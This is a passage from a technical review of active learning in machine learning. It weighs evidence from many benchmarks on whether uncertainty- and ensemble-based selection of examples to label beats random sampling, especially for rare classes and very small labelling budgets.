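The poor results for BALD and the variation ratio are weak evidence about ensembles, because Gashi and colleagues used single-model versions of both. Their variation ratio is one minus the network's highest class probability. It should rank images much as entropy does, since both scores come from the same probabilities, so its much worse performance is odd. Details of the code may explain part of the difference.

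Gashi and colleagues objected that the gains from Beluch and colleagues' ensemble might come from extra computation instead of better selection, but they did not test that ensemble. The objection does not hold for Beluch and colleagues' main comparison, which gave the ensemble its own random baseline.

They also found that selection and semi-supervised training each made the other more effective, contrary to the 2019 result at small budgets. With 1,000 labels on CIFAR-10, entropy selection reached 92.5% accuracy and random selection 91.8%. But the two methods were already 1.3 points apart at 250 labels, the size of the starting set, when selection should not yet have had any effect. Selection may therefore not explain the later gap either.

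Selection did worse on text. In *On the Fragility of Active Learners for Text Classification*, Ghose and Nguyen (2024) asked what happens if a practitioner always uses active learning. They combined five data sets, seven ways of turning text into a prediction, four selection rules plus random selection, and two batch sizes. They ran each of the 350 resulting configurations three times, up to 5,000 labels. At every round they tuned the model and, where necessary, calibrated its probabilities, two steps that they say many studies skip.

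The active rules did worse than random selection 51.8% of the time. On average, their F1 score (an accuracy measure that gives every class equal weight) was 0.74% lower than that of random selection. When they matched or beat random selection, the average improvement was only 0.89%. Results were most erratic when there were few labels, which is when a gain would be most valuable, and all methods converged as labels accumulated.

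The main exception was RoBERTa, a pretrained language model that Ghose and Nguyen retrained on the labelled examples in every round. With RoBERTa, selection lost to random sampling only 7.7% of the time and improved the score by about 1% on average. The other six set-ups also used pretrained representations of text, but kept them fixed and trained only a simple classifier on top. Ghose and Nguyen suggest that training a model end to end gives it a more coherent representation of the data, which makes it better at identifying informative examples. They could not separate the effect of end-to-end training from that of RoBERTa's particular pretraining.

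Ghose and Nguyen's results are much less favourable than those of Siddhant and Lipton, who found that BALD beat random selection in every language setting they tried. The studies do not directly contradict each other, because Ghose and Nguyen tested neither BALD nor any rule based on ensemble disagreement. But together they show that success with one selection rule and kind of model does not reliably predict success with another.

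### A setting that nobody can tune in advance

The validation paradox also applies to a selection method's own settings, because tuning them takes labels. Ren, Lahrichi and colleagues (2023), in *Does Deep Active Learning Work in the Wild?*, measured the effect of one such setting, the pool ratio, which is the number of candidates the algorithm scores divided by the number it sends for labelling. They labelled 40 examples at a time, so a ratio of 2 meant choosing from 80 random candidates and a ratio of 64 meant choosing from 2,560.

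They tested eleven methods on eight regression problems, in which a network predicts numbers instead of classes. The problems included predicting the position of a robot arm, the noise from an aircraft wing and the light that a layered material reflects. Random selection and all eleven methods made their predictions with an ensemble of ten networks, except on one problem, where they used five. Each run started with 80 labels and lasted 50 rounds, with five runs for each combination of method and problem.

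Eight of the eleven methods did worse than random selection at some settings, and some did so frequently. No method had one ratio that was best on every problem. Using the ratio that was most often best for a method usually helped, but many methods still did worse than random selection on some problems.

A larger pool contains more informative examples, but its highest-scoring candidates tend to lie close together, so the batch fills up with near-duplicates. Gashi and colleagues created an extreme case by putting five copies of every CIFAR-10 image in the pool. With 20,000 labels, entropy selection reached 84.0%, while random selection reached 91.7%.

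Ren and colleagues' results for ensembles are better than their headline suggests. Query by committee, which chose the inputs where the ten networks' predictions varied most, usually beat random selection, but it lost at some settings on the simplest problem, a sine wave with a changing frequency. With a bonus for distance from points already labelled, query by committee never did worse than random selection on any problem at any ratio. However, the same was true of a rule that used distance alone, which needs no ensemble to choose inputs. BALD with dropout did badly at several settings, which fits the earlier evidence that dropout chooses inputs less well than real ensembles do.

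As in the chemistry and physics studies, the labels had little or no noise. They came from formulas, simulations or models fitted to earlier experiments. These problems also had at most 14 input variables, so the distance between inputs was a more useful guide than the distance between the raw pixels of two photographs would be.

### Benchmarks since 2024 and pretrained features

Later benchmarks often contradict each other, according to a review by Gonsior, Rieß and colleagues (2025), *Survey of Active Learning Hyperparameters*. In one comparison, random selection beat most strategies in 89% of the experiments, while in another, entropy beat random selection across several data sets. One group repeated another's large benchmark and got substantially different results, with more than half of the strategies not significantly better than random selection. Many of these comparisons used simpler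 models than deep networks. Gonsior and colleagues then ran more than 4.6 million combinations of data set, model, batch size and other settings. They argue that two studies with different settings will agree only by chance, and they also found that how a strategy is implemented has a surprising influence on its results.

Most of the sceptical image studies trained networks from scratch, whereas many practitioners now start from a network pretrained on a large dataset. Pretraining could weaken the case for active selection by improving the accuracy achieved with randomly chosen examples. It could also strengthen the case by improving the model's uncertainty estimates.

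Werner, Schmidt-Thieme and Yalavarthi (2025), in *The Role of Active Learning in Modern Machine Learning*, tested both stages of this argument on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a set of scene photographs. Their baseline was a ResNet-18 with plain training and random selection, and they measured average accuracy over all the rounds. Active learning alone improved this average by 1 to 4%, while augmentation and pretraining with random selection improved it by up to 60%.

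They then gave every method the best combination of augmentation and pretraining for each data set. For the scene photographs, this was a network pretrained on ImageNet, with augmentation that blends pairs of images and their labels. Three rules still beat random selection consistently, but core-set did not. The simplest of the three was margin sampling, which picks images whose two most likely classes have nearly equal probabilities. They repeated each experiment 20 times, which makes this stronger evidence than the two or three trials of Mittal and colleagues. It suggests that the gain shrinks but does not disappear. Werner and colleagues recommend active learning only for the last few percentage points, after the cheaper techniques are in place.

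Part of their argument is that active learning takes more computation. In their set-up, active learning on CIFAR-10 took 20 rounds of training, whereas with random selection they could have obtained all the labels at once and trained a single network. They did not test ensembles, but training five networks per round would have raised the total to 100.

Pretrained features also allow selection before the model has any labels for the task. *MedCAL-Bench* (2025) tested this on medical images. With features from one large vision model, the best selection method on one data set scored 71.18 on average and random selection scored 71.15. On another data set, the best method scored 83.33 and random selection 79.45. But all the methods in the benchmark choose typical or varied images, and none uses uncertainty, so these results are not evidence for or against ensemble disagreement.

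Gupte, Aklilu and Nirschl (2024) are more optimistic in *Revisiting Active Learning in the Era of Vision Foundation Models*. They argue that earlier findings about active learning may not hold with strong pretrained features, and they propose a rule for choosing images that combines uncertainty from dropout with variety. Similarly, in regression, the committee became reliable only after Ren and colleagues added a reward for variety.

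### What the null results leave open

Of the studies here that compared active selection with random sampling in detail, only three used disagreement between separately trained networks. Mittal and colleagues ran their ensemble twice. Munjal and colleagues tested theirs thoroughly, but with one acquisition function and mostly one network design. Ren and colleagues found that their ensemble usually beat random sampling. The evidence that active selection in general adds little to good training is therefore stronger than the evidence that ensembles add nothing.

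Batch size is another limitation. Munjal and colleagues added 5% or 10% of the data set per round, so they chose 2,500 or 5,000 images from one set of scores. The committee might have done better with smaller batches.

A non-significant difference also does not prove that two methods are equal. *Finally Outshining the Random Baseline* (2026), which compares methods for 3D medical scans across 24 configurations, describes its significance test as conservative. With many methods and few configurations, the test can miss differences that would matter in practice.

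The choice of data sets may be the most important gap. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain the same number of images of every class, so a random sample of a few thousand already covers all the classes fairly evenly. In a hospital's scans or a wildlife camera's photographs, the cases of interest can be rare, and a random sample may contain hardly any. The retinopathy experiment of Beluch and colleagues was closer to this situation, and the ensemble found more than twice as many diseased images as random selection did. Munjal and colleagues tried one uneven version of CIFAR-100, in which some classes had many more starting labels than others. Random selection was ahead for the first two rounds, and a dropout method overtook it in the last. They concluded that active learning had no consistent advantage there either, but one artificial imbalance with five runs per method cannot rule out a benefit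 where the rare class is the one that matters.

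## The case that it depends on the data set, above all on rare classes

On a third view, the favourable and sceptical results are both correct, and they differ because the data sets differ, above all in how rare the important classes are.

### Why rare classes favour selection

Suppose that 1 example in 1,000 is positive, meaning it belongs to the class of interest. A random sample of 500 then contains half a positive on average, and the chance that it contains none is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%. Finding 50 positives would require labeling about 50,000 random examples. If one in ten of the examples picked by a selection rule were positive, it would require about 500 labels.

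In a pool with ten equally common classes, a random sample of 500 examples includes about 50 from each class, give or take seven, so active learning can help mainly by choosing harder or more varied examples within each class.

Selecting uncertain examples can find rare positives because a model soon becomes confident about the obvious negatives, which make up most of the pool. Positives are much more common among the few examples that remain uncertain. But the model first needs some positives in its training data. If the starting set contains none, every network in an ensemble will learn to label everything negative, and the networks will rarely disagree.

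The size of the gain also depends on how researchers measure performance. In this example, a model that labels every item negative is 99.9% accurate. Studies of rare classes therefore often use balanced accuracy, which averages the share of correct answers in each class, so that a rare class counts as much as a common one.

### A test on two held-back data sets

Lüth and colleagues blamed the literature's contradictory results on five common flaws in evaluation. Papers tested selection on too few kinds of data, too few sizes of starting set and too few batch sizes. Many also did not tune their classifiers, or did not compare selection with other ways of reducing the number of labels needed, such as pretraining. None of the earlier studies they reviewed avoided all five flaws.

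Lüth and colleagues compared random sampling with four selection rules on five image collections. They developed their procedure on three of them: CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which are balanced, and an uneven version of CIFAR-10 with 4,500 training images of aeroplanes and only 90 of trucks. They then tried it on two collections they had held back. ISIC-2019 contains images of skin lesions, about half of which are ordinary moles. MIO-TCD contains traffic-camera images, of which about half show cars and only 0.3% show non-motorised vehicles.

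Lüth and colleagues ran every rule at three budgets. On MIO-TCD, which has 11 classes, the starting sets held 55, 275 or 1,100 labels. Each round added the same number of labels, until the total reached ten times the starting size. They trained the networks either from scratch or after pretraining on the unlabelled images. For each budget, they tuned the learning rate, regularisation and augmentation on a separate validation set.

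The tuning made the random baseline strong. The network in this study reached about 44% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 200 random labels, while a network trained by Bengar and colleagues needed 1,000 to reach the same accuracy. A badly trained baseline is therefore unlikely to explain the study's gains.

The table shows the accuracy gain of two of the rules over random selection at the largest budget, in percentage points averaged over all rounds. For the two held-out data sets, it shows the gain in balanced accuracy instead. BADGE selects examples that are both uncertain and different from one another.

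| Collection | Classes | BADGE, from scratch | BALD, from scratch | BADGE, pretrained | BALD, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | balanced | +0.7 | +0.5 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | balanced | +1.5 | +1.8 | +1.0 | +0.3 |
| Uneven CIFAR-10 | imbalanced | +3.1 | +3.3 | +1.5 | +1.9 |
| ISIC-2019 | imbalanced | +3.6 | +2.6 | +2.1 | +3.7 |
| MIO-TCD | imbalanced | +5.5 | +8.2 | +2.0 | −9.3 |

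The two versions of CIFAR-10 give the cleanest comparison, because they contain the same kinds of photograph. For networks trained from scratch, BADGE's lead was 3.1 points when the classes were uneven and 0.7 when they were even. The uneven pool was also smaller, with 12,600 images instead of 45,000. That should have reduced the lead, since every method ended up with 10,000 of its images labelled.

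The gains on imbalanced data did not require a measure of uncertainty. Core-set selects only for images unlike those already labelled, and rare classes probably supply many such images. When networks were trained from scratch, it had the largest lead over random selection on all three imbalanced data sets, reaching 10.3 points on MIO-TCD. With pretraining, however, it fell 2.8 points behind random selection on MIO-TCD.

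Lüth and colleagues conclude that BADGE never did worse than random selection, which is slightly too strong. Their tables cover 30 combinations of data set, budget and training method, excluding semi-supervised training. BADGE's average was below that of random selection in 4 of them, compared with 10 for BALD, 12 for core-set and 16 for entropy. Most of BADGE's shortfalls were small. The largest was 1.7 points, on ISIC-2019 at the smallest budget, where the random baseline's standard deviation across runs was 2.4 points. With only three runs per method, this could easily be chance. BALD's loss of 9.3 points on MIO-TCD is unlikely to be chance, because the standard deviations there were below one point.

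None of the four rules used a full ensemble. BALD measured disagreement between 50 dropout passes through one network, and the dropout acted only on the features that enter the network's final classifier. All 50 passes therefore started from the same features for each image, which makes them a much weaker committee than five separately trained networks. BALD's failures are thus weak evidence about real ensembles, and its successes don't show that real ensembles would do well on rare classes, although the retinopathy result of Beluch and colleagues suggests that they can.

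Semi-supervised training helped little on the two held-back data sets, although it had made selection look unnecessary in the experiments of Mittal and colleagues. On ISIC-2019, the best semi-supervised network's balanced accuracy was 31.3% with 40 labels and only 26.3% with 200. Lüth and colleagues saw so little benefit that they did not try combining the method with active learning there. They had shortened the training to save computation, which may have hurt its results.

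Tuning also remained a problem. Networks trained from scratch got worse at around 7,000 labels on both held-back data sets, because the settings chosen on the starting labelled set no longer suited the larger one. On ISIC-2019, a lower learning rate raised balanced accuracy from 52.6% to 55.6%, a gain nearly as large as BADGE's average lead there.

### One match in 300,000 pairs

Mussmann, Jia and Liang (2020), in *On the Importance of Adaptive Data Collection for Extremely Imbalanced Pairwise Tasks*, studied a far more extreme imbalance. One task was to decide whether two questions from Quora mean the same thing, and only about 1 in 300,000 of the 38 billion possible training pairs was a match. The other task, WikiQA, was to decide whether a sentence from Wikipedia answers a question, and about 1 in 53,000 training pairs was a match.

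Researchers usually avoid this problem by collecting pairs that already look similar, which gives a more balanced data set. Models trained on such data did well on similar-looking test pairs but failed on the full range of pairs. They often matched unrelated questions because their training data contained few obvious non-matches.

Mussmann and colleagues measured this with average precision. The model ranks all pairs by how likely they are to match, and average precision is 100% if every match ranks above every non-match. The best models trained on the existing data sets scored 2.4% on both tasks.

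For active learning, they first labelled the 2,048 pairs that a pretrained language model rated most similar. In each later round, they labelled the pairs whose probability under the current model was closest to 50%. The table compares this with other ways of using the same number of labels, 232,100 for Quora and 16,640 for WikiQA.

| Pairs chosen for labelling | Quora: matches found | Quora: average precision | WikiQA: matches found | WikiQA: average precision |
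|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1 | 2.8% | 1 | 1.3% |
| Most similar, chosen once | 16,422 | 25.1% | 169 | 8.2% |
| Most likely matches, updated each round | 103,181 | 32.4% | 757 | 15.1% |
| Most uncertain, updated each round | 87,594 | 32.5% | 742 | 20.1% |

The gap between 2.8% and 32.5% is far larger than any gain on a balanced image collection, but random selection is a very weak baseline here because nobody would label 232,100 random pairs to find one match. A more useful baseline is to label the pairs that looked most similar at the start, which requires neither uncertainty estimates nor repeated rounds. That rule alone achieved three-quarters of active learning's improvement over random selection on Quora and a little over a third on WikiQA.

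Uncertainty sampling still did better than the fixed rule with far fewer labels. On the Quora development set, it reached 22.6% with 16,640 labels, while the fixed rule reached 21.9% with all 232,100.

Part of uncertainty sampling's advantage came from the non-matches it chose. Mussmann and colleagues trained a model on as many matches and non-matches as uncertainty sampling had selected, but drew both at random. Average precision was only 19.0% on Quora and 8.5% on WikiQA. So the model needs both examples of the rare class and examples that resemble the rare class without belonging to it. The model tends to be unsure about these similar examples.

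The experiment took its labels from the existing data sets and treated any pair without a recorded match as a non-match. Mussmann and colleagues checked some of the model's apparent errors on Quora by hand and found that many were real matches missing from the data set's labels. The reported precision therefore probably understates how well uncertainty sampling worked.

These results come from a single model's uncertainty, so they support selection for rare classes but don't show that disagreement between models adds anything. Scoring all 38 billion pairs one by one is impractical, and a small random subset would contain hardly any uncertain pairs. Mussmann and colleagues instead used a model that turns each question into a vector, then found likely matches with a fast search for neighbouring vectors. An ensemble would be harder to use at this scale because it would have to repeat that search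 for every member.

Their method also relied on a good starting set. They cite Attenberg and Provost (2010), who found that active learning did worse than a deliberately balanced sample on other imbalanced tasks, mainly because a useful starting set was hard to find. A pretrained language model solved that problem for similar questions, but it may not for a rare disease that looks unlike anything in its training data.

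### Fifty runs instead of three

Properties of the data other than class rarity also matter. In *A Cross-Domain Benchmark for Active Learning*, Werner, Burchert and colleagues (2024) compared 11 selection rules on images, text and tables, and ran every experiment 50 times. They left class imbalance to future work, so their results show how much the performance of selection rules varies for other reasons.

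The best rules overall were margin sampling, Galaxy (which looks for neighbouring examples with different predicted classes) and BADGE. Their average ranks, from 1 (best) to 13, were 4.8, 4.9 and 5.1, compared with 9.2 for random selection. No rule was best on all the data. Least-confidence sampling, which picks the examples whose top class has the lowest probability, ranked first on images but was not among the best on text or tables.

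None of the 11 selection rules used separately trained networks. The closest was BALD with five dropout passes, which ranked first among the rules on Splice, a data set of DNA sequences, but last on CIFAR-10, below random selection.

The same contrast appeared when a simple classifier learned from pretrained features and each batch held five examples. BALD's accuracy, averaged over the whole run, was 68.1% on CIFAR-10, against 61.6% for random selection. On USPS, a set of handwritten digits, it was 33.2%, against 47.6% for random selection. These figures are averages over 50 runs, so chance cannot explain the 6.5-point gain on CIFAR-10 and the 14.4-point loss on USPS.

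Werner and colleagues also measured how misleading a few runs can be. They ran margin sampling 100 times on Splice, then repeatedly drew three or five of those runs, treating each draw as a published experiment. Margin sampling scored well above random selection in some draws and below it in others, although its true average was higher than random selection's.

A rough calculation from their figures shows why. With one label per round, margin sampling averaged 76.9% on Splice and random selection 76.0%, with standard deviations between runs of 2.1 and 1.6 points. If the runs are independent and their results roughly normally distributed, random selection would come out ahead in about 28% of comparisons with three runs per method, but in less than 1% of comparisons with 50.

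*Towards Comparable Active Learning* (Werner, Burchert and Schmidt-Thieme, 2023), an earlier version of the benchmark, found that results from fewer than 10 runs were unreliable and that outliers disappeared only with 42 or more runs. It also cites a meta-analysis by Zhou and colleagues in which selection methods showed significant gains only in the papers that introduced them. Noise could produce this pattern if researchers publish a new method when its first few runs look good.

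Differences between data sets persist even when experiments are repeated many times. Lu, Li and Lin (2023), in *Re-Benchmarking Pool-Based Active Learning for Binary Classification*, tested 17 rules, including query by committee, and repeated each experiment 100 times on small data sets and 10 times on large ones. On a data set of sonar echoes, the best rule beat random selection by 3.0 points, while on another data set the best rule beat it by only 0.02. More than half of the rules had no significant advantage over random selection. But these experiments used a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, so they are only indirect evidence about deep networks.

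Lu and colleagues also found one reason why two earlier benchmarks gave conflicting results on uncertainty sampling. The method worked less well when one kind of model selected the examples and a different kind was trained on them, because the two models may be uncertain about different examples. Munjal and colleagues may have had a milder form of this problem, since they used a committee to select images for a separate network.

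### Choosing a rule without testing it

If the best rule depends on the data, a practitioner needs to know which one suits a new pool. The validation paradox makes this hard to find out. On MIO-TCD, the largest-budget experiment used 11,000 labels per rule. Comparing four rules and random selection on that pool might take around 50,000 labels to save some part of 11,000.

Results on one data set can be a poor guide to another. A practitioner with a pretrained network might have picked BALD because, at the largest budget, it had the biggest lead of the four rules on both versions of CIFAR-10. On MIO-TCD, that choice would have lost 9.3 points. Lüth and colleagues held back two data sets to expose such failures, and they recommend BADGE because it was the most consistent rule, though often not the best.

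A small pilot might not have helped either. For networks trained from scratch on MIO-TCD, BALD was 2.6 points behind random selection at the smallest budget and 8.2 points ahead at the largest, so a pilot that stopped at 550 labels would have ruled out BALD.

Even a practitioner who has settled on one rule needs some random labels. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* explains that actively chosen labels are unsuitable for measuring how good the finished model is. Uncertainty sampling collects the hard cases, so a model tested on them looks worse than it is, and a confidence threshold set on them will be wrong for ordinary data. Validation therefore needs a separate random sample, which reduces the number of labels saved. Lüth and colleagues used 5,500 validation labels in the largest MIO-TCD experiment, half as many as in the final training set.

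With a very rare class, the validation set has the same problem as random training data. At 1 positive in 1,000, those 5,500 labels would include only five or six positives, too few to measure how often the model misses them. Selection can therefore reduce the number of labels needed to train on a rare class much more than the number needed to check the result.

Wildlife monitoring should suit active learning, because many species are rare and only experts can identify some of the calls and images. The biodiversity review covers 164 studies, many of which had no random baseline. Among those that did, seven reported how many labels they saved, and the average was 64%. Seven studies are a small sample, and the average may be inflated because researchers may be more likely to publish a figure when it is good.

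Active learning did not always beat random selection. Kholghi and colleagues tested seven rules on long environmental recordings, and margin sampling was the only one that never beat the baseline. Moller and colleagues found that uncertainty sampling was behind random selection for much of the learning curve, although their study also reported the largest saving of the seven, at 89%.

Without a baseline, the savings can be misleading. Camera traps take many nearly identical pictures of the same animal or empty clearing, so a small random sample may be enough to train a good model. According to the review, a reported saving of more than 99% may come as much from this repetition as from the selection rule.

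Most of these studies also used existing labels instead of asking an expert to label new examples. The examples that confuse a model, such as a faint call or a half-hidden animal, are often hard for people too. Experts take longer to label them and sometimes have to skip them, so a rule that halves the number of labels may save much less than half of the expert's time.

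## Starting with few labels

Active learning often does no better than random selection when labels are scarce, which is when it should help most. Researchers call this the cold start problem.

### What an ensemble can learn from ten labels

Suppose a pool has ten equally common classes and the starting set is ten random images. Each class has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of being absent, so the set covers about 6.5 classes on average. About one in 2,800 such sets covers all ten.

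Every network in the ensemble then trains without any examples of three or four classes. If the starting set has no trucks, each network must assign a truck to some other class. If all five networks choose "car", the variation ratio is zero, even though labeling the image would be very useful. If they split between "car" and "ship", the truck gets a high score, but the split comes from randomness in training, such as the random starting weights, and not from anything the networks have learned about trucks.

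The classes that do have labels are also a problem. Many different solutions fit ten images, so the networks may disagree about most of the pool, which would make the ranking largely noise.

In a balanced pool with ten classes, 20 random labels cover 8.8 classes on average and 50 cover 9.95, so missing classes soon stop being a problem. The problem lasts much longer when some classes are rare. Non-motorised vehicles make up 0.3% of the MIO-TCD traffic images, so a random set of 55 labels would miss them 85% of the time.

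### Typical examples first

Noisy scores explain why active learning might only match random selection, but not why it sometimes does worse. *Active Learning on a Budget* (Hacohen, Dekel and Weinshall, 2022) argues that uncertain examples are the wrong ones to label at first, even if the model could identify them perfectly.

Their theory divides the data into an easy region and a hard region, which the model learns separately. A share p of the data is in the easy region. With m₁ labels in the easy region and m₂ in the hard one, the total error is

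p · E(m₁) + (1 − p) · E(α · m₂),

where E is a falling error curve and α sets how much a label in the hard region is worth. In their example, p = 0.8, α = 0.1 and E(m) = e⁻ᵐ. If random sampling has supplied m labels so far, one more label reduces the error at a rate of 0.8e^(−0.8m) in the easy region and 0.02e^(−0.02m) in the hard one.

At m = 1, these rates are 0.36 and 0.02, so an easy label is worth 18 times as much as a hard one. At m = 10, the easy region is almost fully learned, and a hard label is worth about 60 times as much as an easy one. The best strategy flips at m ≈ 4.7. (These are the model's own units, not label counts from a real experiment.)

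Hacohen and colleagues prove that the preference reverses in this way if the error falls to zero faster than any power of the number of labels, under some further technical conditions. But real data do not split into two regions that a network learns independently, and noisy labels keep the error above zero. The theory explains why the preference might reverse, but practitioners cannot use it to predict when.

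The theory favours examples the model would find easy, but a model with ten labels cannot identify those reliably either. Their method, TypiClust, looks for typical examples instead, which requires no labels:

1. Train a network on the unlabelled pool so that similar images get similar features.
2. Divide the pool into as many clusters as there will be labels after this round.
3. Take the largest clusters that contain no label, and from each pick the image closest on average to its 20 nearest neighbours.

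In tests on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and subsets of ImageNet, mostly adding between one and ten labels per class in each round, TypiClust beat random selection by a wide margin. The other selection rules, including BALD, entropy and core-set, only matched random selection or did worse. TypiClust's gain was largest with semi-supervised training. With labels for only ten CIFAR-10 images, the network reached 93.2% accuracy, 39.4 percentage points more than when the ten images were chosen at random.

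Missing classes explain much of that gain. If ten random labels cover 6.5 classes, a network that never predicts the others can reach at most about 65% accuracy, so it cannot achieve 28 of the 39 points. But TypiClust clearly beat a random sample balanced across the classes, so choosing typical images must have helped too.

Hacohen and colleagues tested whether better uncertainty estimates would solve the problem. They trained an "oracle" network on all of CIFAR-10 and used it to pick the images with the smallest margin between the two most likely classes. A new network trained on those images did worse than one trained on images chosen by ordinary uncertainty sampling. This is good evidence that hard images make poor first examples, but weaker evidence against an ideal ensemble, because the oracle picks images that remain confusing after training on 50,000 labels, whereas an ensemble should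 pick those that are confusing after training on ten.

### Covering the pool

Yehuda, Dekel and colleagues (2022), in *Active Learning Through a Covering Lens*, reach a similar conclusion with a geometric argument. They consider a classifier that gives each image the label of the nearest labelled image, and draw a ball of radius δ around every labelled image. Coverage is the share of images that fall inside at least one ball. Purity is the share of all images whose own ball of radius δ contains only images of the same class.

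The classifier can make a mistake in two ways. The image may lie outside every ball, or it may lie inside one but have a nearest labelled neighbour of another class, in which case its own surroundings are impure. So

error ≤ (1 − coverage) + (1 − purity).

Larger balls increase coverage but reduce purity. With many labels, small balls can cover the whole pool, so it makes sense to require full coverage and shrink the radius, which is roughly what core-set does. With five or ten labels, full coverage needs balls so large that they mix the classes. Core-set also uses its few labels on outliers, because those are the hardest points to cover.

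Their method, ProbCover, fixes the radius and accepts partial coverage. It repeatedly picks the image whose ball contains the most images not yet covered, which always achieves at least 63% of the best possible coverage. Purity depends on labels that haven't been collected yet, so ProbCover estimates it by treating clusters as classes. It then uses the largest radius at which 95% of the balls are pure.

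ProbCover did best with about one label per class. On CIFAR-10, it beat core-set when choosing the first 100 labels. When the methods added 5,000 labels to an existing 5,000, core-set beat random selection and ProbCover was the least effective. ProbCover did much worse when it measured distances between raw pixels instead of learned features.

### How few labels are too few?

Zhao, Jiang and Chen (2024), in *Direct Acquisition Optimization for Low-Budget Active Learning*, measured how long the cold start lasts on CIFAR-10. They began with 10 labels, added 10 per round for 50 rounds, and repeated this with five random seeds. They compared random selection with seven popular rules, including entropy, BALD, core-set and BADGE. Almost none of the rules beat random selection with fewer than 500 labels (1% of the pool), and none did so reliably with fewer than 100 (0.2%).

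Missing classes cannot explain all of this, because 50 random labels cover all ten classes about 95% of the time.

The percentages are also a poor guide to other data sets. A network learns from the labels it has, so doubling the pool would halve both percentages without making the task harder. On MNIST, Gal and colleagues found that active learning greatly reduced the number of labels needed in experiments with fewer than 400 labels, well under 1% of that collection.

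Zhao and colleagues' own method estimates how much each new label would reduce the error across the pool. It approximates the effect of retraining, since training a new network for every candidate would take far too long. It did better than the popular rules on seven image collections, though only slightly on one with 196 models of car.

Machnio, Nielsen and Mehdipour Ghazi (2026), in *A Mechanism-Driven Theory of Phase Transitions in Active Learning*, looked for the points at which the best kind of selection rule changes. They tracked quantities such as the difference in class mix between the labelled set and the pool, then fitted breakpoints to the curves. They describe three phases, which favour typical examples, then coverage, then uncertainty. The breakpoints were at 5,000 and 8,300 labels on CIFAR-10, and at 6,700 and 37,900 on CIFAR-100. The number of phases is partly a matter of choice,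 since four or five segments scored better than three on their statistical criterion.

These low-budget comparisons used single networks or dropout, not separately trained ensembles. Such ensembles may do somewhat better, as the early probabilities in Beluch and colleagues' experiments suggest, but Mittal and colleagues found only a marginal lead over random selection at small budgets.

### Choosing the first labels by clustering

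Clustering can choose the starting set because it needs no labels. Gupte and colleagues tested this with features from DINOv2, a large vision model pretrained on unlabelled photographs. They labelled one image per class on average and trained a simple classifier on the features. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 48.0% with random images and 72.4% with the images nearest the cluster centres. The gain was 22 to 26 points on all four image collections. Missing classes probably matter here too, since 100 random images cover only about 63 of 100 equally common classes.

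The advantage of a clustered start faded quickly when all later CIFAR-100 labels were random, falling to 13.6 points at two labels per class, 3.7 at four and 0.4 at eight. With entropy selection, it was still 8.4 points at four labels per class, probably because entropy selection works badly after a poor start.

Object detection shows the same pattern. Mirzaee, Fallah Estalkhzir and Mohammadi (2026), in *Enhancing Active Learning Performance with Initial Data Selection Based on Foundation Models*, chose the first 50 aerial photographs either by clustering or at random, then used the same active learning rule in both cases. The detection score (mAP50, out of 100) was 43.8 with clustering and 37.2 with random selection. Four rounds later, the scores were 56.9 and 56.4.

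In medical imaging, clustering can also compete with later rounds of active learning. *From Cold Start to Active Learning* (2026) reports that choosing the first scans by clustering matched or beat choosing them at random at every budget. In a comparison that included active learning rules, clustering alone reached an overlap score of 0.956 (1 is a perfect outline), compared with 0.941 for entropy selection and 0.922 for random selection.

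The result depends heavily on the features used for clustering. *MedCAL-Bench* compared 14 pretrained models as sources of features. On spleen scans with 2% of the slices labelled, the average score over seven selection rules ranged from 35.1 to 59.8, depending only on which model supplied the features. Models trained on medical images were no better than general ones. A practitioner would need labels to tell which model works best, so the validation paradox applies to the first batch as well.

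### Do pretrained features remove the problem?

Gupte and colleagues argue that uncertainty sampling works even at small budgets when a network has strong pretrained features. Their results support this only when the method also selects diverse images. The table shows accuracy in per cent at four labels per class, averaged over five runs that all began with random images. In the last column, the algorithm took the images with the highest BALD scores, 50 times as many as it needed, then clustered them and picked one from each cluster.

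| Collection | Random | BALD | BALD with clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 78.8 | 80.4 | 86.6 |
| Food101 | 77.2 | 62.2 | 77.5 |
| ImageNet-100 | 86.8 | 88.2 | 90.2 |
| DomainNet-Real | 73.1 | 69.3 | 78.0 |

Plain BALD scored 15 points below random selection on food photographs, despite the strong features. Adding clustering closed the whole gap, which suggests that BALD was choosing many similar images.

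Gupte and colleagues also found no sign that the best strategy switches from choosing typical examples to choosing uncertain ones. But on Food101, TypiClust reached 77.0% at two labels per class, while the best of their clustered uncertainty rules reached 72.3%. By eight labels per class, the best uncertainty rule was slightly ahead. There seems to be a short early phase in which typical examples work better.

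Machnio and colleagues' results are consistent with that interpretation. When they used features from self-supervised training, the CIFAR-100 breakpoints fell from 6,700 and 37,900 labels to 700 and 11,000. Feature quality also affected the methods designed for few labels. With one set of pretrained features, TypiClust barely beat random selection.

In text classification, uncertainty sampling may add little when labels are few. *Modeling Data Diversity for Joint Instance and Verbalizer Selection in Cold-Start Scenarios* (2025) used the pretrained language model RoBERTa with 32 labels. On film reviews, accuracy was 82.4% with uncertainty sampling and 81.8% with random selection. On restaurant and business reviews with five possible ratings, uncertainty sampling reached 46.6%, below the 48.9% for random selection. The paper's own method, which seeks varied examples, reached 89.5% and 53.3%.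 It also chooses the words that stand for each class, so example selection may not account for the whole gain.

For tabular data, *Active In-Context Learning for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tested TabPFN, a pretrained model that takes labelled rows as input and makes predictions without retraining. With up to 100 labels, TabPFN with active selection gave the best results on 15 of 20 data sets. On several others, random selection with the same model matched or beat the active rules, and no single rule was consistently best.

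Pretrained features may also fail where selection could help most. *Active Learning with Task-Driven Representations for Messy Pools* (2025) found that features learned without labels can work poorly on messy pools, which contain a lot of irrelevant or imbalanced data. These features may not separate the classes that matter for the task. TypiClust favors large clusters, so it could also miss a rare class, although it still performed best at small budgets on an imbalanced version of CIFAR-10.

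### One rule for every budget

Since the flip comes at a different point on each data set, a practitioner cannot simply plan to switch rules after a fixed number of labels. Bae, Oliveira and Sutherland (2024), in *Uncertainty Herding*, propose a rule that makes the change gradually. It chooses a set of images to maximise the average over the pool of

U(x) · k(x, nearest labelled image),

where U(x) is the model's uncertainty about image x, and k is a similarity that falls from 1 towards 0 with distance. A new label therefore counts for more if it lies close to many uncertain images.

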